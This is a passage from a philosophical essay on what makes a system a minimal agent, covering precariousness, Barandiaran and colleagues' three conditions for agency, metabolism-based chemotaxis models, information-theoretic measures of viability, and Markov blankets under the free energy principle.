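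This would be a serious problem if adaptivity required the bacterium to measure *d* itself. Accepting a stand-in that works often enough is more reasonable, and Di Paolo's qualification "in some circumstances" allows this. But it means that nobody can establish that a response is adaptive by watching it unless they also know what the system needs.

### Precariousness

An organism needs to respond because it would not last otherwise. Enactivists, who explain cognition through how living things sustain themselves, call this condition precariousness. *The theoretical foundations of enaction* (Beer and Di Paolo, 2023) divides it into three kinds of fragility and illustrates each with a glider from the Game of Life.

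A system has systemic fragility if some encounters can destroy it as a whole. A single badly placed square, for example, can break up a glider. A system has processual fragility if the processes that make it up would run down without each other's support. One "on" square taken from a glider and left alone turns off at the next step because it has no "on" neighbours. A system has thermodynamic fragility if it depends on a continuing flow of energy and matter. Nothing in Conway's rules corresponds directly to fuel, so the glider is only an analogy here.

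Processual fragility also depends on how one divides the system. The glider described earlier includes a row of three "on" squares that, left alone, persists as a different pattern, flipping between horizontal and vertical forever. An investigator who isolated only single squares would miss this and conclude that the glider's parts cannot survive separately.

Ordinary machines mostly lack the processual kind. Montévil and Mossio observe that a computer's components do not disintegrate when someone takes it apart, and neither do the pieces of a broken rock. But proteins degrade within a living cell, and the cell has to keep replacing them. Bich links this to the resilience of organisms. A damaged artefact generally stays damaged, while a system that is always rebuilding its parts already has the means to repair them.

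A flame is very precarious in three respects. A draught can destroy it, its combustion and its air current each stop without the other, and it needs constant fuel. So precariousness cannot distinguish the bacterium from the flame, though it may distinguish both from a robot.

Bacterial spores pose the opposite problem. A spore has shut down most of its activity and can stay dormant for a long time until conditions improve. In that state it is more like a stone than a swimming cell. We could say that it stops acting for a while and keeps the capacity to resume, as people usually say of someone under anaesthetic, but then a definition has to refer to capacities as well as present activity.

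### Whether the difference is only one of degree

A sceptic may accept all these distinctions and still think that the bacterium only does more of what the flame does. A flame also recovers from small disturbances. It straightens after a draught bends it, and if it shrinks briefly, its remaining heat can melt enough wax to restore it. The first cells also arose from nonliving chemistry, so there must have been intermediate cases.

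*Biological regulation* (Bich, Mossio and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes two ways a system can withstand a disturbance. In dynamic stability, the disturbance spreads through the processes that maintain the system, and their ordinary interactions return the system to a stable state. Regulation requires a dedicated subsystem that controls those processes and is dynamically decoupled from them, meaning that its activity can vary without simply following changes in theirs.

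The recovering flame and the repaired membrane in the 1974 simulation both have dynamic stability, but neither contains a part whose job is to modify the rest. The bacterium *Synechococcus* does. It both photosynthesizes and converts nitrogen into a usable form, but photosynthesis releases oxygen, which poisons the enzyme that converts the nitrogen. According to Bich, the bacterium keeps the two processes apart with an internal clock that tracks day and night and switches on different genes at different times. The clock modifies these processes without capturing light or converting nitrogen itself.

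This is a good reply, though it doesn't draw a perfectly sharp line. The clock's proteins come from the same metabolism they help to control, so the decoupling is partial, and it could have been weaker still in the first cells. But a flame has no regulatory subsystem, not even a weak one. The sceptic is probably right that the history was gradual, but wrong to infer that the two organisations differ only in degree.

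Soto and Sonnenschein draw the line by ancestry instead. That rule separates today's bacteria from flames, but it would also exclude the first organism, which had no parent.

Systems between a flame and a bacterium also can't all be ranked on a single scale. López-Díaz and Gershenson start from a diagram of a full biological organisation and delete particular relations from it. The weaker organisations that result form a partial order, which means that only some pairs can be ranked. The same is true when systems are compared by the conditions discussed here. A protocell with closure but no regulation maintains its own parts but cannot respond to danger, whereas the robot that drives to its charger responds to danger but does not maintain its own parts, so neither ranks above the other.

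## Three conditions: an individual, a source of action, a norm

The 2009 definition by Barandiaran and colleagues connects self-maintenance with action by requiring that what a system does to its surroundings help keep that same system going. A protocell that maintains its own parts but cannot respond to danger has roughly the first of these, and a robot that drives to its charger has roughly the second. The definition sets three conditions: an agent has to be an individual, it has to be the source of what it does, and its norm has to come from the system itself. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that each condition is necessary. They also argue that the three are jointly sufficient, because they find it very hard to conceive of a system that meets all of them and is not an agent.

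### Who draws the boundary

Gravity holds the solar system together and fastenings hold a clock together, so both have more unity than the objects on a desk. But Barandiaran and colleagues think this doesn't settle what belongs to the clock as a clock, because that depends on somebody's interest in telling the time. They think people usually treat robots as individuals on equally weak grounds, namely that the parts move as one body and the whole does something a designer or onlooker finds useful.

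The philosopher Hans Jonas argued in 1968 that people grant an artefact its identity, whereas a living thing owns its identity outright. The regress argument builds on this contrast:

1. An agent must be an individual, distinct from its surroundings.
2. Suppose that anything is an individual only because some observer distinguishes it from its surroundings.
3. An observer who does this is also an agent.
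4. That observer is then an individual only because of a further observer, who needs another, and the series never ends.

The three theorists conclude that an agent must define its own individuality. Their regress argument shows only that not every agent can get its identity from another agent. It leaves open that a robot could act with an identity its engineers defined. Ruling out the robot as an agent requires a further reason, and the best candidate is the norm condition.

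The regress argument is more convincing as a point about history. Bacteria were swimming towards food long before there were biologists. If bacteria became individuals only when biologists identified them as such, their individuality could not help explain how biologists came to exist.

The proposal is that a system defines its own boundary through the dependencies among its processes. A process belongs to the system if it depends on at least one other process in the network and enables at least one other. Sugar diffusing through a pond feeds a bacterium, but the diffusion does not depend on the bacterium, so it lies outside the system. This idea is close to closure of constraints, except that the members can be processes of any kind and need not stay unchanged while they operate.

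Beavers are a hard case for this criterion. Their pond protects them, and the dam that holds it lasts only because they keep repairing it. By the test of mutual dependence, the upkeep of the dam seems to be part of the beaver. Barandiaran and colleagues leave open whether features of the environment that depend on an agent should count as part of it, and what status tools have. As they wanted, their criterion doesn't require anyone to find the grouping useful, but the boundary it gives may be far outside the animal's body.

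### The gliding bird and the diver

An active verb doesn't always describe an action, as when we say that the sun rises. Every individual exchanges matter and energy with its surroundings, so an account of action has to pick out the exchanges the individual is responsible for. Interactional asymmetry is the condition that the individual, and not only its surroundings, modulates the exchange.

One explanation of the asymmetry, which draws on Kauffman and on Ruiz-Mirazo and Moreno, is that an agent gathers and channels the energy for what it does. A cell acts when it pumps ions (electrically charged atoms or molecules) out through its membrane, but not when water floods in and bursts it. A bacterium acts when it swims, but not when a current carries it.

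A gliding bird does not fit the energetic account. The wind supplies most of the energy and the bird only moves its wings slightly, yet it is flying somewhere, and hardly anyone would deny that this is an action. A defender of the account could reply that the wing movements use the bird's own energy, but the amount is tiny compared with what the wind supplies. If those movements are what make the flight the bird's action, the reason must be something other than how much energy they use.

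The other account is statistical. An investigator records the states of the system and its environment over time and measures how well changes in each predict later changes in the other. If changes in the system tend to come first, the system is the source. Barandiaran and colleagues object that the usual measures assume that the data's statistical properties stay constant over time and that any nonlinearity is weak. Many real interactions violate these assumptions. They also compare someone diving off a cliff into the sea with someone falling off it. Gravity and air resistance dominate both descents almost entirely, and the two differ physically only for a split second at the edge. Statistics could detect this difference only from a large sample of almost identical falls.

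The diver is a weaker counterexample than the bird. The bird shows that energy was the wrong thing to look for, while the diver shows only that the asymmetry can be hard to detect. A statistician could fairly reply that we should look at the split second that matters.

Their own account drops the language of causes and speaks of modulation, which they write as follows:

dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

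Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q

*S* is the state of the system and *E* is the state of its environment. The first two equations are symmetrical, since how each state changes depends on both. *Q* stands for all the conditions that determine how the two affect each other, and *p* for the part of *Q* that the system can alter. The third equation introduces an asymmetry, because during some interval *T* the system's state changes *p*, while the environment typically has no comparable effect.

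Before the dive, the diver's body interacts with solid rock. A sequence of muscle movements changes the conditions of that interaction, and the diver goes into free fall. The same movements on flat ground would produce only a small jump, so the rest of *Q* matters as well. The bird tilts a wing and alters how the wind acts on it, without supplying the wind's energy. An agent doesn't need to alter its interactions continuously, and in an extreme case it might only be able to break one off.

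This handles both examples well, but it depends on a distinction between variables and parameters that may not exist in the world. A modeller could include the angle of the wing in *S* as another variable. The symmetrical equations would then cover the tilt, leaving nothing for the third equation to describe. Barandiaran and colleagues reply that some constraints, such as the diver's relation to the cliff edge, cannot easily be rewritten as variables. But they list the modeller's freedom among their unsolved problems and ask for a more principled account. Until somebody provides one, this condition would be the hardest to apply to an unfamiliar object.

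A related dispute concerns the free energy principle, a mathematical framework that models organisms as keeping themselves in the states expected of them by minimising a quantity called free energy. Miguel Aguilera and colleagues argued in 2021 that its mathematics applies only to systems whose interactions with the environment are symmetrical, which would make it unsuitable for describing agents. Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, think it is too soon to give up on the framework. They grant that it also covers swinging pendulums, which cannot change their relation to their surroundings, but distinguish these from systems that choose actions by the free energy expected to result. They hope the framework can represent such systems at least approximately.

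Asymmetry is not enough for agency. A tornado changes its surroundings far more than they normally change on their own, and Barandiaran, in his later restatement, grants that this causal asymmetry is real. He still doesn't call the tornado an agent, because it can do nothing to keep itself going when the weather changes.

### From precariousness to norms

A person with Parkinson's disease is an individual, and their body produces their tremor, but the tremor isn't something they do. Barandiaran and colleagues explain this by the absence of a norm. Unlike the laws of nature that govern a planet's orbit, a norm is something a system can fail to follow, as when someone reaches for a cup and misses.

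Norms can also be present without action. When a cat warms her kitten, the kitten's temperature stays within the range it needs, so the heat exchange satisfies a norm set by the kitten's own body. But the mother modulates the exchange, so the kitten is not the agent. The same is true of a patient in surgery.

The harder task is to explain where a system's own norms come from. The argument from self-maintenance runs roughly like this:

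1. A living system is a network of processes that would run down without one another.
2. It therefore continues only while certain conditions hold, inside it and around it.
3. The system's own organisation determines what those conditions are. No designer or observer chooses them.
4. Nothing guarantees that the conditions will hold, and the system has to keep doing things to meet them.
5. So what the system actually does can differ from what it would have to do in order to continue.
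6. There is therefore something it ought to do, by a standard that belongs to it.

Barandiaran illustrates this with an idealised protocell that runs on three reactions:

A → B + W

B → C + M

C + F → 2A

*F* is food, *W* is waste and *M* is the material of the membrane. Each turn of the cycle uses one *A* and ends with two, so the network can replace what it loses. *B* has to yield *M* fast enough to replace membrane that decays. The membrane has to let food in slowly enough that the cell doesn't burst, but fast enough that the cycle doesn't run down. The protocell can meet or miss these definite rates, which follow from how it works.

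A critic can accept the first five steps and reject the sixth. The protocell must admit food at a certain rate to survive, but it doesn't follow that it has a reason to survive. An engine also needs oil to keep running, and nobody infers that it ought to have oil for its own sake. James DiFrisco, a philosopher and theoretical biologist at the Francis Crick Institute, raises a related worry in Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different* (2026). He thinks the word "agency" gets its meaning from the way people talk about one another's intentions and deliberations, so extending it to all life risks tacitly attributing self-awareness to it.

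Part of the reply is that a norm here is only a standard of success and failure. A bacterium does not weigh up whether to go on living, and the argument doesn't need it to. Barandiaran writes that a cell has compelling "reasons" to seek food, but he puts the word in quotation marks and notes elsewhere that he uses it very liberally, so that "goals" or "norms" would do as well.

An engine without oil seizes up, but it still exists and a mechanic may repair it, whereas a cell whose processes have all stopped permanently is no longer a cell. Jonas expressed this by saying that "To be" is the intrinsic goal of a metabolising thing. An observer might judge the engine by its speed, noise or fuel consumption, and no fact about the engine favours one of these standards over the others. The cell, however, exists only because it has so far met the conditions for continuing to exist, so those conditions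 have a better claim to be the cell's own standard.

The reply shows that the standard is not arbitrary. But "ought" also suggests that failing to meet the standard matters, to the cell or to someone else, and the reply doesn't show that. This may be acceptable for a minimal definition, which only needs a difference between success and failure that no outsider imposes.

A candle flame is still a problem for this argument. It too exists only while it burns, and it needs oxygen, so if the argument works for the protocell, it seems to give the flame a norm as well. One could accept this and deny that the flame is an agent because it does nothing about its norm. Barandiaran instead argues that in simple physical patterns such as convection currents, no part makes a distinctive contribution to the whole. The reactions in a protocell do different jobs that must fit together, and he locates functions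 and norms in that fit.

### The definition and its verdicts

Having set out the conditions, Barandiaran and colleagues describe the kind of organisation that would produce them. A system *S* is an agent for a particular coupling *C* with an environment *E* if and only if:

1. *S* is an open autonomous system in *E*. This means that
   - *S* is a network of processes, each of which depends on at least one other and enables at least one other, and any of which would tend to run down if isolated from the network;
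   - *E* consists of the processes outside *S* that can affect it and that it affects;
   - *S* depends on certain conditions, which *S* itself specifies and which in turn depend on *E*.
2. *S* modulates *C* adaptively. This means that
   - *S* brings about a change in the constraints that determine *C*;
   - the resulting change in *C* contributes to maintaining some of the processes that make up *S*.

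None of these clauses mentions action or agency, so the definition avoids the circularity that the paper identifies in older ones. It also makes agency relative to a coupling. The same person is an agent when diving but not when trembling, so we don't have to decide whether people with tremors are agents in general.

The table applies the three conditions to five cases. The theorists give or describe the verdicts directly, except the one on the robot, which is implicit in what they write about robots.

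| System and interaction | Individual? | Source of the interaction? | Norm of its own? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell during passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the result benefits the cell | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Protocell pumping ions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Khepera robot moving round an arena | No | Doubtful | No | No |

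The protocell qualifies because it works against the direction the ions would drift by themselves, and because this keeps its internal concentrations within the range it needs. It doesn't have to move from place to place to qualify. Most people would hesitate to call this an action, and according to the paper, swimming up a food gradient comes closer to the intuitive idea.

The Khepera fails mainly because its standards come from outside. Barandiaran and colleagues write that a system which only satisfies externally imposed norms, such as a function someone chose for it to optimise, should not serve as a model of agency. An agent must benefit or suffer from its actions in a way that affects whether it can carry on. The robot's wheels turn just as well after a bad run as after a good one. Barandiaran and colleagues don't want roboticists to stop using such machines, which can still help explain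 one aspect of agency at a time.

Read literally, the definition has two defects. The word "adaptively" requires much less here than in Di Paolo's 2005 paper, where a system had to distinguish dangerous tendencies from safe ones. Here a change in the coupling only has to help. A flame seems to satisfy every clause, since its processes depend on one another and it melts wax, which changes its own fuel supply in a way that keeps it burning. The accompanying discussion excludes the flame by requiring an agent to compensate for deviations from a norm, and the definition should include that requirement.

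The other defect is that the definition leaves no room for mistakes. If a modulation must contribute to self-maintenance, a bacterium that swims into a trap is not acting badly but failing to act at all. Yet the possibility of failure was the whole point of the norm condition. The natural repair is to require a kind of modulation that usually helps, which raises the question of how usual is usual enough. (Agents that destroy themselves on purpose are a separate and harder problem.)

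### A bacterium governed by its own metabolism

Barandiaran and colleagues add in a footnote that the agent as a whole must do the modulating. If one part of the system regulated the rest by a fixed norm, regardless of the rest's state, they would count that part as an external constraint even though it lies inside the system. This is hard to reconcile with the dedicated subsystem that Bich, Mossio and colleagues require for regulation. Barandiaran and colleagues acknowledge that they have not settled the status of reflexes, which serve the organism but run independently of the rest of it.

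*E. coli* seems to control its swimming with such a subsystem. In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler showed that it swims towards some substances it cannot use and ignores others that it metabolises extensively. Biologists concluded that how well the cell is feeding does not affect how its receptors control its motors. But more recent work has found that in *Azospirillum brasilense*, a soil bacterium, blocking the metabolism of one attractant abolishes the attraction only to that substance. Researchers have also found signs of metabolic influence in *E. coli*.

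Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo (2010), in *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis*, asked how much a cell could do without receptors. They placed 100 simulated bacteria, evenly spaced, in a square 200 units across. In each one, a catalyst turns a material resource and an energy resource into more of the same catalyst, plus waste. The catalyst decays, so a bacterium without resources gradually loses it. Each bacterium normally swims straight ahead, and its chance of tumbling at any step is proportional to its catalyst concentration.

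A well-supplied bacterium therefore tumbles so often that it hardly moves, and a starving one wanders at random. Unlike *E. coli*, it doesn't compare the present concentration with an earlier one. It just tends to stop wherever its metabolism is going well. The researchers then varied what the square contained:

- **One source of food.** The bacteria gathered around it, although nothing in them detects food as such.
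- **A second food spread evenly everywhere.** The bacteria mostly stayed where they were, since they could live well anywhere, and the original source lost its attraction.
- **Two sources, and later an inhibitor that blocks the use of one.** The bacteria left the source they could no longer use and continued to gather at the other.
- **Food everywhere, and later a concentrated patch of inhibitor.** They moved away from the patch without having any receptor for the poison.
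- **Two necessary ingredients in different places.** The ingredient on the right attracted only those bacteria that had already wandered through a strip on the left and absorbed the other.
- **Two resources increasing in perpendicular directions, with a poison in between.** Over 50 trials the bacteria collected where the combination let their metabolism run, and not where either resource was most plentiful.

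The first four results match observations of real bacteria. The model's mechanism may also exist in nature. Fumarate, a product of ordinary metabolism, acts directly on the motor of *E. coli* and makes tumbling more likely, as the catalyst does in the simulation. Egbert and colleagues noted that nobody had yet tested whether living cells find food this way.

In defining agency, the 2009 paper left open how a system can respond to norms that depend on its whole organisation. The model helps answer this question. The simulated bacterium needs to keep producing the catalyst, whose concentration also controls its swimming. The bacterium can therefore respond to how it is doing without needing a separate part to represent that. This lets it cope with substances that neither it nor its ancestors have met. In a follow-up, *Behavioral metabolution*, Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo describe this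 as an intrinsic evaluation of a new situation, made on the spot.

The simulation is a proof of concept, as the paper says. Swimming costs the simulated bacteria no energy, and they never use up the food around them. The researchers chose the energies of the reactions by hand, partly to produce the behaviour that interested them, and did not study how much the results depend on those choices. The metabolism doesn't build the membrane either, so the programmers supplied the individual as well as the reactions. The paper also reports that the catalyst doesn't strictly need to produce more of itself, which is more awkward for a theory of self-maintenance. A simpler reaction would have generated much of the same behaviour.

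The programmers also chose the link between catalyst and tumbling. If they had reversed it, the bacteria would have stopped where they starved and kept swimming where they were well fed, even with the same metabolism and the same conditions for survival. So a system's organisation can give it a norm without giving it a tendency to follow that norm. In living bacteria, natural selection presumably produced that tendency.

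Egbert (2013), in *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, used a similar model to show that simple behaviour based only on metabolism fails to prolong survival in some situations, and that behaviour based only on the environment fails in others. A simple switch between the two combined them effectively. If that holds for real cells, requiring the agent as a whole to govern its behaviour is too strict, because fairly independent parts may do much of what keeps an organism alive.

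### Habits that keep themselves going

The definition doesn't restrict the network to chemistry. Barandiaran and colleagues mention alternatives, including loops in which movement changes sensation and sensation prompts movement. On their view, being alive isn't necessary for agency, but it is sufficient, at least when the organism has to regulate its exchanges.

This matters to roboticists because it is hard to build a machine that produces its own body. Di Paolo suggested in 2003 that they look for self-maintenance in behaviour instead. Kiverstein and colleagues call this sensorimotor autonomy and describe it as stable patterns of sensing and moving that sustain themselves. They claim that such patterns can ground an artificial agent's values and goals much as metabolism grounds those of a living one.

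A man smokes after dinner because he craves a cigarette, and smoking sustains the craving. If he stopped for long enough, both would fade. The habit needs conditions such as a supply of cigarettes, and when he runs out he walks to the shop. Each of the first five steps in the argument for norms has a counterpart in this habit. The habit is precarious, its own organisation determines what it needs, and it can fail.

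But the sixth step now implies that giving up smoking is a failure by the habit's standard, though it is probably the best thing the man could do for his health. Barandiaran and colleagues expect organisms to contain several overlapping self-maintaining systems, from metabolism to social life, and allow some of these to regulate others. They don't explain which system's norms count as the man's when the systems conflict.

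One might answer that a single habit is too small a unit. A person has thousands of habits, which support and limit one another, and the norm might be to keep them coherent as a whole. This is more plausible, and close to the 2009 paper's notion of the coherence of behaviour. It would explain why someone in perfect health can be acting badly by their own standards.

However, the extension loses the strongest part of the original argument. The standard of continuing seemed to belong to the cell because a cell that fails to meet it ceases to exist. A robot whose habits dissolve still exists, with its body intact and its battery charged. Either the agent is the web of habits and the machine merely hosts it, or the norms belong to the habits and we still need an explanation of how they become the robot's.

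In *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?*, Guckelsberger and Salge treat a truly intrinsic value function as the central requirement for such machines. This is a measure of better and worse that comes from the agent itself. They propose an information-theoretic measure based on the agent's embodiment. Such a measure need not refer to anyone's plans for the machine, but an engineer still has to decide to install it, whereas no one had to give the protocell its need for food.

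## Measuring self-maintenance without knowing what a system is made of

Barandiaran and colleagues hoped that an investigator could one day apply a definition of agency to a set of variables without knowing what the variables stand for. Their three conditions are hard to use this way. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) recounts McGregor's 2016 complaint that their definition is hard to express mathematically. Some researchers have instead started with quantities that apply to any physical system, such as entropy, and tried to build an account of self-maintenance from them.

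### Viability as low entropy

Entropy here measures, in bits, how uncertain a system's state is. If a system is certain to be in one state, its entropy is 0 bits. If it is equally likely to be in any of 1,024 states, its entropy is 10 bits, because it takes ten yes-or-no questions to find out which. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much learning the state of one system reduces uncertainty about another. For example, a rock's temperature carries information about the weather, although the rock doesn't use that information.

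Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, wanted to separate the information a system needs from information it merely has. They define "semantic information" as the information about its environment that a system needs in order to go on existing. Their basic procedure has four steps:

1. Divide the world into a system and its environment, and state how likely each combination of the two is at the start.
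2. Let them interact until some later time τ, and work out the system's entropy *S* at that time. Its viability is *V* = −*S*.
3. Go back to the start and scramble the pairing. The same systems meet the same environments, but at random, so the state of one no longer carries information about the other. Then run the interaction again.
4. Subtract one viability from the other: Δ*V* = *V*(actual) − *V*(scrambled).

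Δ*V* is the value of the information, meaning the viability that the system loses without it.

Entropy can indicate whether a system is alive because living states are an extremely small share of the possible ones. Kolchinsky and Wolpert cite an estimate that, for each arrangement of an *E. coli*'s atoms that makes a living bacterium, there are about 2 to the power of 46 million possible arrangements. So if a bacterium's entropy is high, it is almost certainly dead, and an investigator can conclude this without knowing which states are the living ones.

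### A forager with an imperfect sensor

Suppose that food is equally likely to be in either of two places. A forager has a sensor that is right 90% of the time. It goes where the sensor points, and it lives only if it finds the food. Without the sensor it would have 1 bit of uncertainty about where the food is. With the sensor, it has the uncertainty of an event with a 90% chance:

H(0.9) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

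So the sensor carries about 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

Count being alive as one state and being dead as 1,024 equally likely states, since there are many more ways for the forager's matter to be arranged once it has fallen apart. (Assume too that a living forager keeps no record of where it went.) The entropy afterwards has two parts, which are the uncertainty about whether the forager is alive and, if it is dead, the 10 bits of uncertainty about which dead state it is in:

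S(actual) = 0.47 + 0.1 × 10 ≈ 1.47 bits

S(scrambled) = 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 bits

Δ*V* = 6 − 1.47 ≈ 4.5 bits

The forager's 0.53 bits of information increase its viability by about 4.5 bits. Kolchinsky and Wolpert call the ratio of viability gained to information, here about 8.5, the thermodynamic multiplier. It compares the benefit of information with the minimum work needed to acquire it, which is generally *k*T ln 2 per bit, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At room temperature, that is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit.

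The value can also be negative. A mutant forager that always goes to the place its sensor doesn't point to dies 90% of the time. Its entropy afterwards is 0.47 + 0.9 × 10 ≈ 9.5 bits, so its information is worth about −3.5 bits, and it would do better with a broken sensor. Under this measure an agent can act badly, which the 2009 definition, read literally, ruled out.

However, most of the 4.5 bits come from the choice of 1,024 dead states. With *N* dead states, the value is 0.53 + 0.4 log₂ *N*, so if a dead forager froze into a single configuration (*N* = 1), the value would be only 0.53 bits. The measure could not then distinguish surviving from dying, because the mutant would also score +0.53. A forager that is 90% likely to be dead in one known state has the same entropy as one that is 90% likely to be alive in one known state.

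Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that a system can have low entropy without being viable, and that a rhinoceros and a human both have low entropy. One could instead define viability as the probability of being in one of the living states. The forager's information would then be worth 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and the mutant's −0.4, with no need to count the dead states. But somebody would have to specify the living states, which is extremely hard even for *E. coli*.

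### Rocks, hurricanes and ice

Suppose that a rock has a 99.9% chance of lasting a year without crumbling, whatever field it lies in. If a researcher swaps rocks among fields at random, each still has a 99.9% chance. The two entropies are equal, so Δ*V* is zero. The rock's viability is high, and its minerals may carry plenty of information about the local bedrock, but this information does nothing to preserve it. (Real fields differ a little in how fast they wear rocks down, so Kolchinsky and Wolpert say only that the value is very low.)

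Birds that remember where they have hidden food are different. If the researcher moves them to random forests, they cannot find their stores and more of them die within a year. Hurricanes depend on a flow of energy, as birds do, but Kolchinsky and Wolpert expect them to score low, because a hurricane moved to another stretch of warm sea under cool air will be much the same an hour later. Candle flames swapped among candles would presumably keep burning too, and a thermostat would last as long in one house as in another. So the measure seems to give flames a low score, and flames were a problem for several earlier definitions.

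But the hurricane's score depends on which surroundings the researcher includes. Suppose the researcher also includes patches of cold sea with no storm over them, and waits a few days instead of an hour. The presence of a storm now carries information about the water. Scrambling puts some storms over cold water, where they die out, so the hurricane's information would probably have a positive value.

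Things that do nothing can also score above zero. A grocer keeps ice in a freezer and candles on a warm shelf, so what an object is made of carries information about the temperature around it. Scrambling that information puts some of the ice on the shelf, where it melts. The information therefore helps preserve the ice, even though the grocer, not the ice, uses it.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert's second measure avoids this problem by leaving the starting arrangement alone and scrambling only the information the system acquires as it goes along. They quantify that information by transfer entropy, which is how much the environment's present state helps predict the system's next state beyond what can be predicted from the system's own present state. In the grocer's shop, it can already be inferred from a block being ice that it is in the freezer, so the transfer entropy is zero. A swimming bacterium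 keeps detecting changes in concentration that could not be inferred from its present state, so its transfer entropy can be above zero.

The measures can also miss systems that do maintain themselves. The protocell that Barandiaran and colleagues count as an agent pumps ions to stay alive. In a perfectly constant fluid, it would have nothing to be informed about, so it would score zero on both measures no matter how much it pumped. Both measure how much a system's survival depends on information, and self-maintenance doesn't always require much information.

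### How much information is enough

The forager needed all the information its sensor gave, but most systems also have information that makes no difference to their survival. To find the useful part, Kolchinsky and Wolpert scramble some of the information by treating certain states of the environment as if the system could not tell them apart. They then look for the scrambling that removes the most information without lowering viability. The amount of semantic information is the mutual information that remains.

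In their example, food is in one of five places in a row, and the agent starts in the middle, knowing where the food is. This knowledge amounts to log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits. But the agent can eat anything within one place of itself, so it needs to know only whether the food is at the left end, at the right end or in between, which takes 1.37 bits. The full 2.32 bits are worth 22.1 bits of viability, a figure that again depends on how much entropy the modellers assigned to death, here 100 bits.

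Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, including Kolchinsky, applied the idea to a more realistic forager in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents* (2023). The forager moves across a plane on which food appears and decays at random places. It burns fuel at a fixed rate and dies when it runs out. It turns towards food that comes within a distance *R* and eats it once within a shorter distance *r*. The researchers added noise to its sense of direction, so that its heading could be wrong by up to a fraction η of 180° either way. They ran the simulation 10,000 times at each of 200 noise levels to estimate the forager's expected lifetime, which they used as the measure of viability instead of negative entropy.

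A little noise made almost no difference, but beyond a critical level the forager's expected lifetime fell sharply. They derived that level from geometry:

η_c = (1/π) sin⁻¹(*r*/*R*)

If the forager can sense food twice as far away as it can reach, the threshold η_c is 1/6. A heading that is off by 30° still brings it just within reach of food at the edge of its sensing range, but with any larger error it will sometimes miss. Each detection gives the forager log₂(1/η) bits, so it needs about 2.6 bits per detection, and more precision barely helps. The threshold stayed the same when the researchers changed the forager's speed or gave it other search patterns, including a random walk.

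Unsurprisingly, a forager needs to aim only as well as its reach requires. The study is more useful as evidence that the method works in a model with many variables, where calculating the original measure in full could be impossible. But Sowinski and colleagues made it work by ignoring everything except the forager's heading, whether it had a target and where the nearest food was. They could do this because they had built the forager and knew which variables mattered. *Exo-Daisy World* (2024), which applies the same approach to a model of a planet and its biosphere, also notes that using it in practice requires simplified ways to define viability and scramble information. Someone studying an object of unknown origin would not know which simplifications were safe.

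The two groups also describe the source of the standard differently. Sowinski and colleagues call viability "endogenously defined", meaning that it comes from the system and its environment, not from an outsider's preferences. Kolchinsky and Wolpert write that the scientist chooses the viability function. Both descriptions are partly right. Once someone has chosen lifetime as the standard, the forager's lifetime is a fact about the forager, but the mathematics doesn't require that choice. *Causal Leverage Density* (2024) generalises the measure so that viability no longer has the primary role, which makes it more flexible but removes what matters most to a theorist of self-maintenance.

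### Markov blankets

A second approach starts from the boundary. In statistics, a Markov blanket is a set of variables that screens one set of variables from another. Take a single gene in three generations of a family. Once you know which versions of the gene a mother has, learning her own mother's versions tells you nothing more about what she will pass on. The mother's versions screen the child's from the grandmother's. In general, if μ stands for what is inside the blanket, η for what is outside and *b* for the blanket itself (η has nothing to do with the forager's noise), the condition is

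p(μ, η | *b*) = p(μ | *b*) p(η | *b*)

The neuroscientist Karl Friston (2013), in *Life as we know it*, used this condition to argue that something like life is almost inevitable. His argument is part of the free energy principle, and goes roughly as follows:

1. Forces between parts of the physical world are mostly short-range, so distant parts affect each other only through what lies between them. What lies between them forms a Markov blanket.
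2. The blanket divides into sensory states, which the outside influences and the inside does not, and active states, which the inside influences and the outside does not.
3. If the whole system settles into a stable long-run pattern, it spends most of its time in a limited range of states. On average, its internal and active states move towards those that are most common for it.
4. One can describe this movement as reducing free energy.

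Free energy, *F*, is the sum of two terms. The first is "surprise", which is high when the states of the system and its blanket are improbable for that system. The second measures how far the internal states, interpreted as probabilities about the outside world, are from the correct probabilities given the blanket. This second term is never negative, so *F* is never less than the surprise. The long-run average of surprise is entropy, so a system that keeps *F* low also keeps its entropy low, and low entropy is what Kolchinsky and Wolpert mean by viability.

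Friston concludes that any such system "will appear to actively maintain its structural and dynamical integrity". The word "appear" matters because the argument shows only that one can describe the system as inferring and acting. He gives a cell's surface as an example of a blanket, and says a candle flame cannot have one because gas leaving its surface destroys any pattern almost instantly.

This argument covers far too much, even though its verdict looks like the one theorists of agency want. Friston expects his criteria to fit almost every real-world system with a stable long-run pattern. A stone has a surface between its inside and its surroundings and stays in much the same state for years, so it too should appear to maintain itself. Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018) argue in *The Markov blankets of life* that every living system has a Markov blanket, with smaller blankets nested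 inside larger ones. Even if they are right, it doesn't follow that everything with a blanket is alive. López-Díaz and Gershenson explicitly deny that a blanket is enough to make something alive or an agent.

### Objections to the free energy principle

Some objections concern the mathematics. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, found that different papers define a Markov blanket in non-equivalent ways. They also gave a counterexample to the original free energy lemma, the step that connects the system's movement with free energy. They don't think these problems rule out the general idea.

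Others concern what kind of thing a blanket is. Bruineberg and colleagues distinguish "Pearl blankets", which are statistical tools named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be the real boundaries of things. They accuse researchers of treating success with the tool as evidence for the boundary. *The empire strikes back* (2021) replies that the two are the same construct in different mathematical settings, and that one can use the free energy principle as a modelling tool. The second point is reasonable, but relying on it means giving up the claim that the boundary exists whether or not anyone models it.

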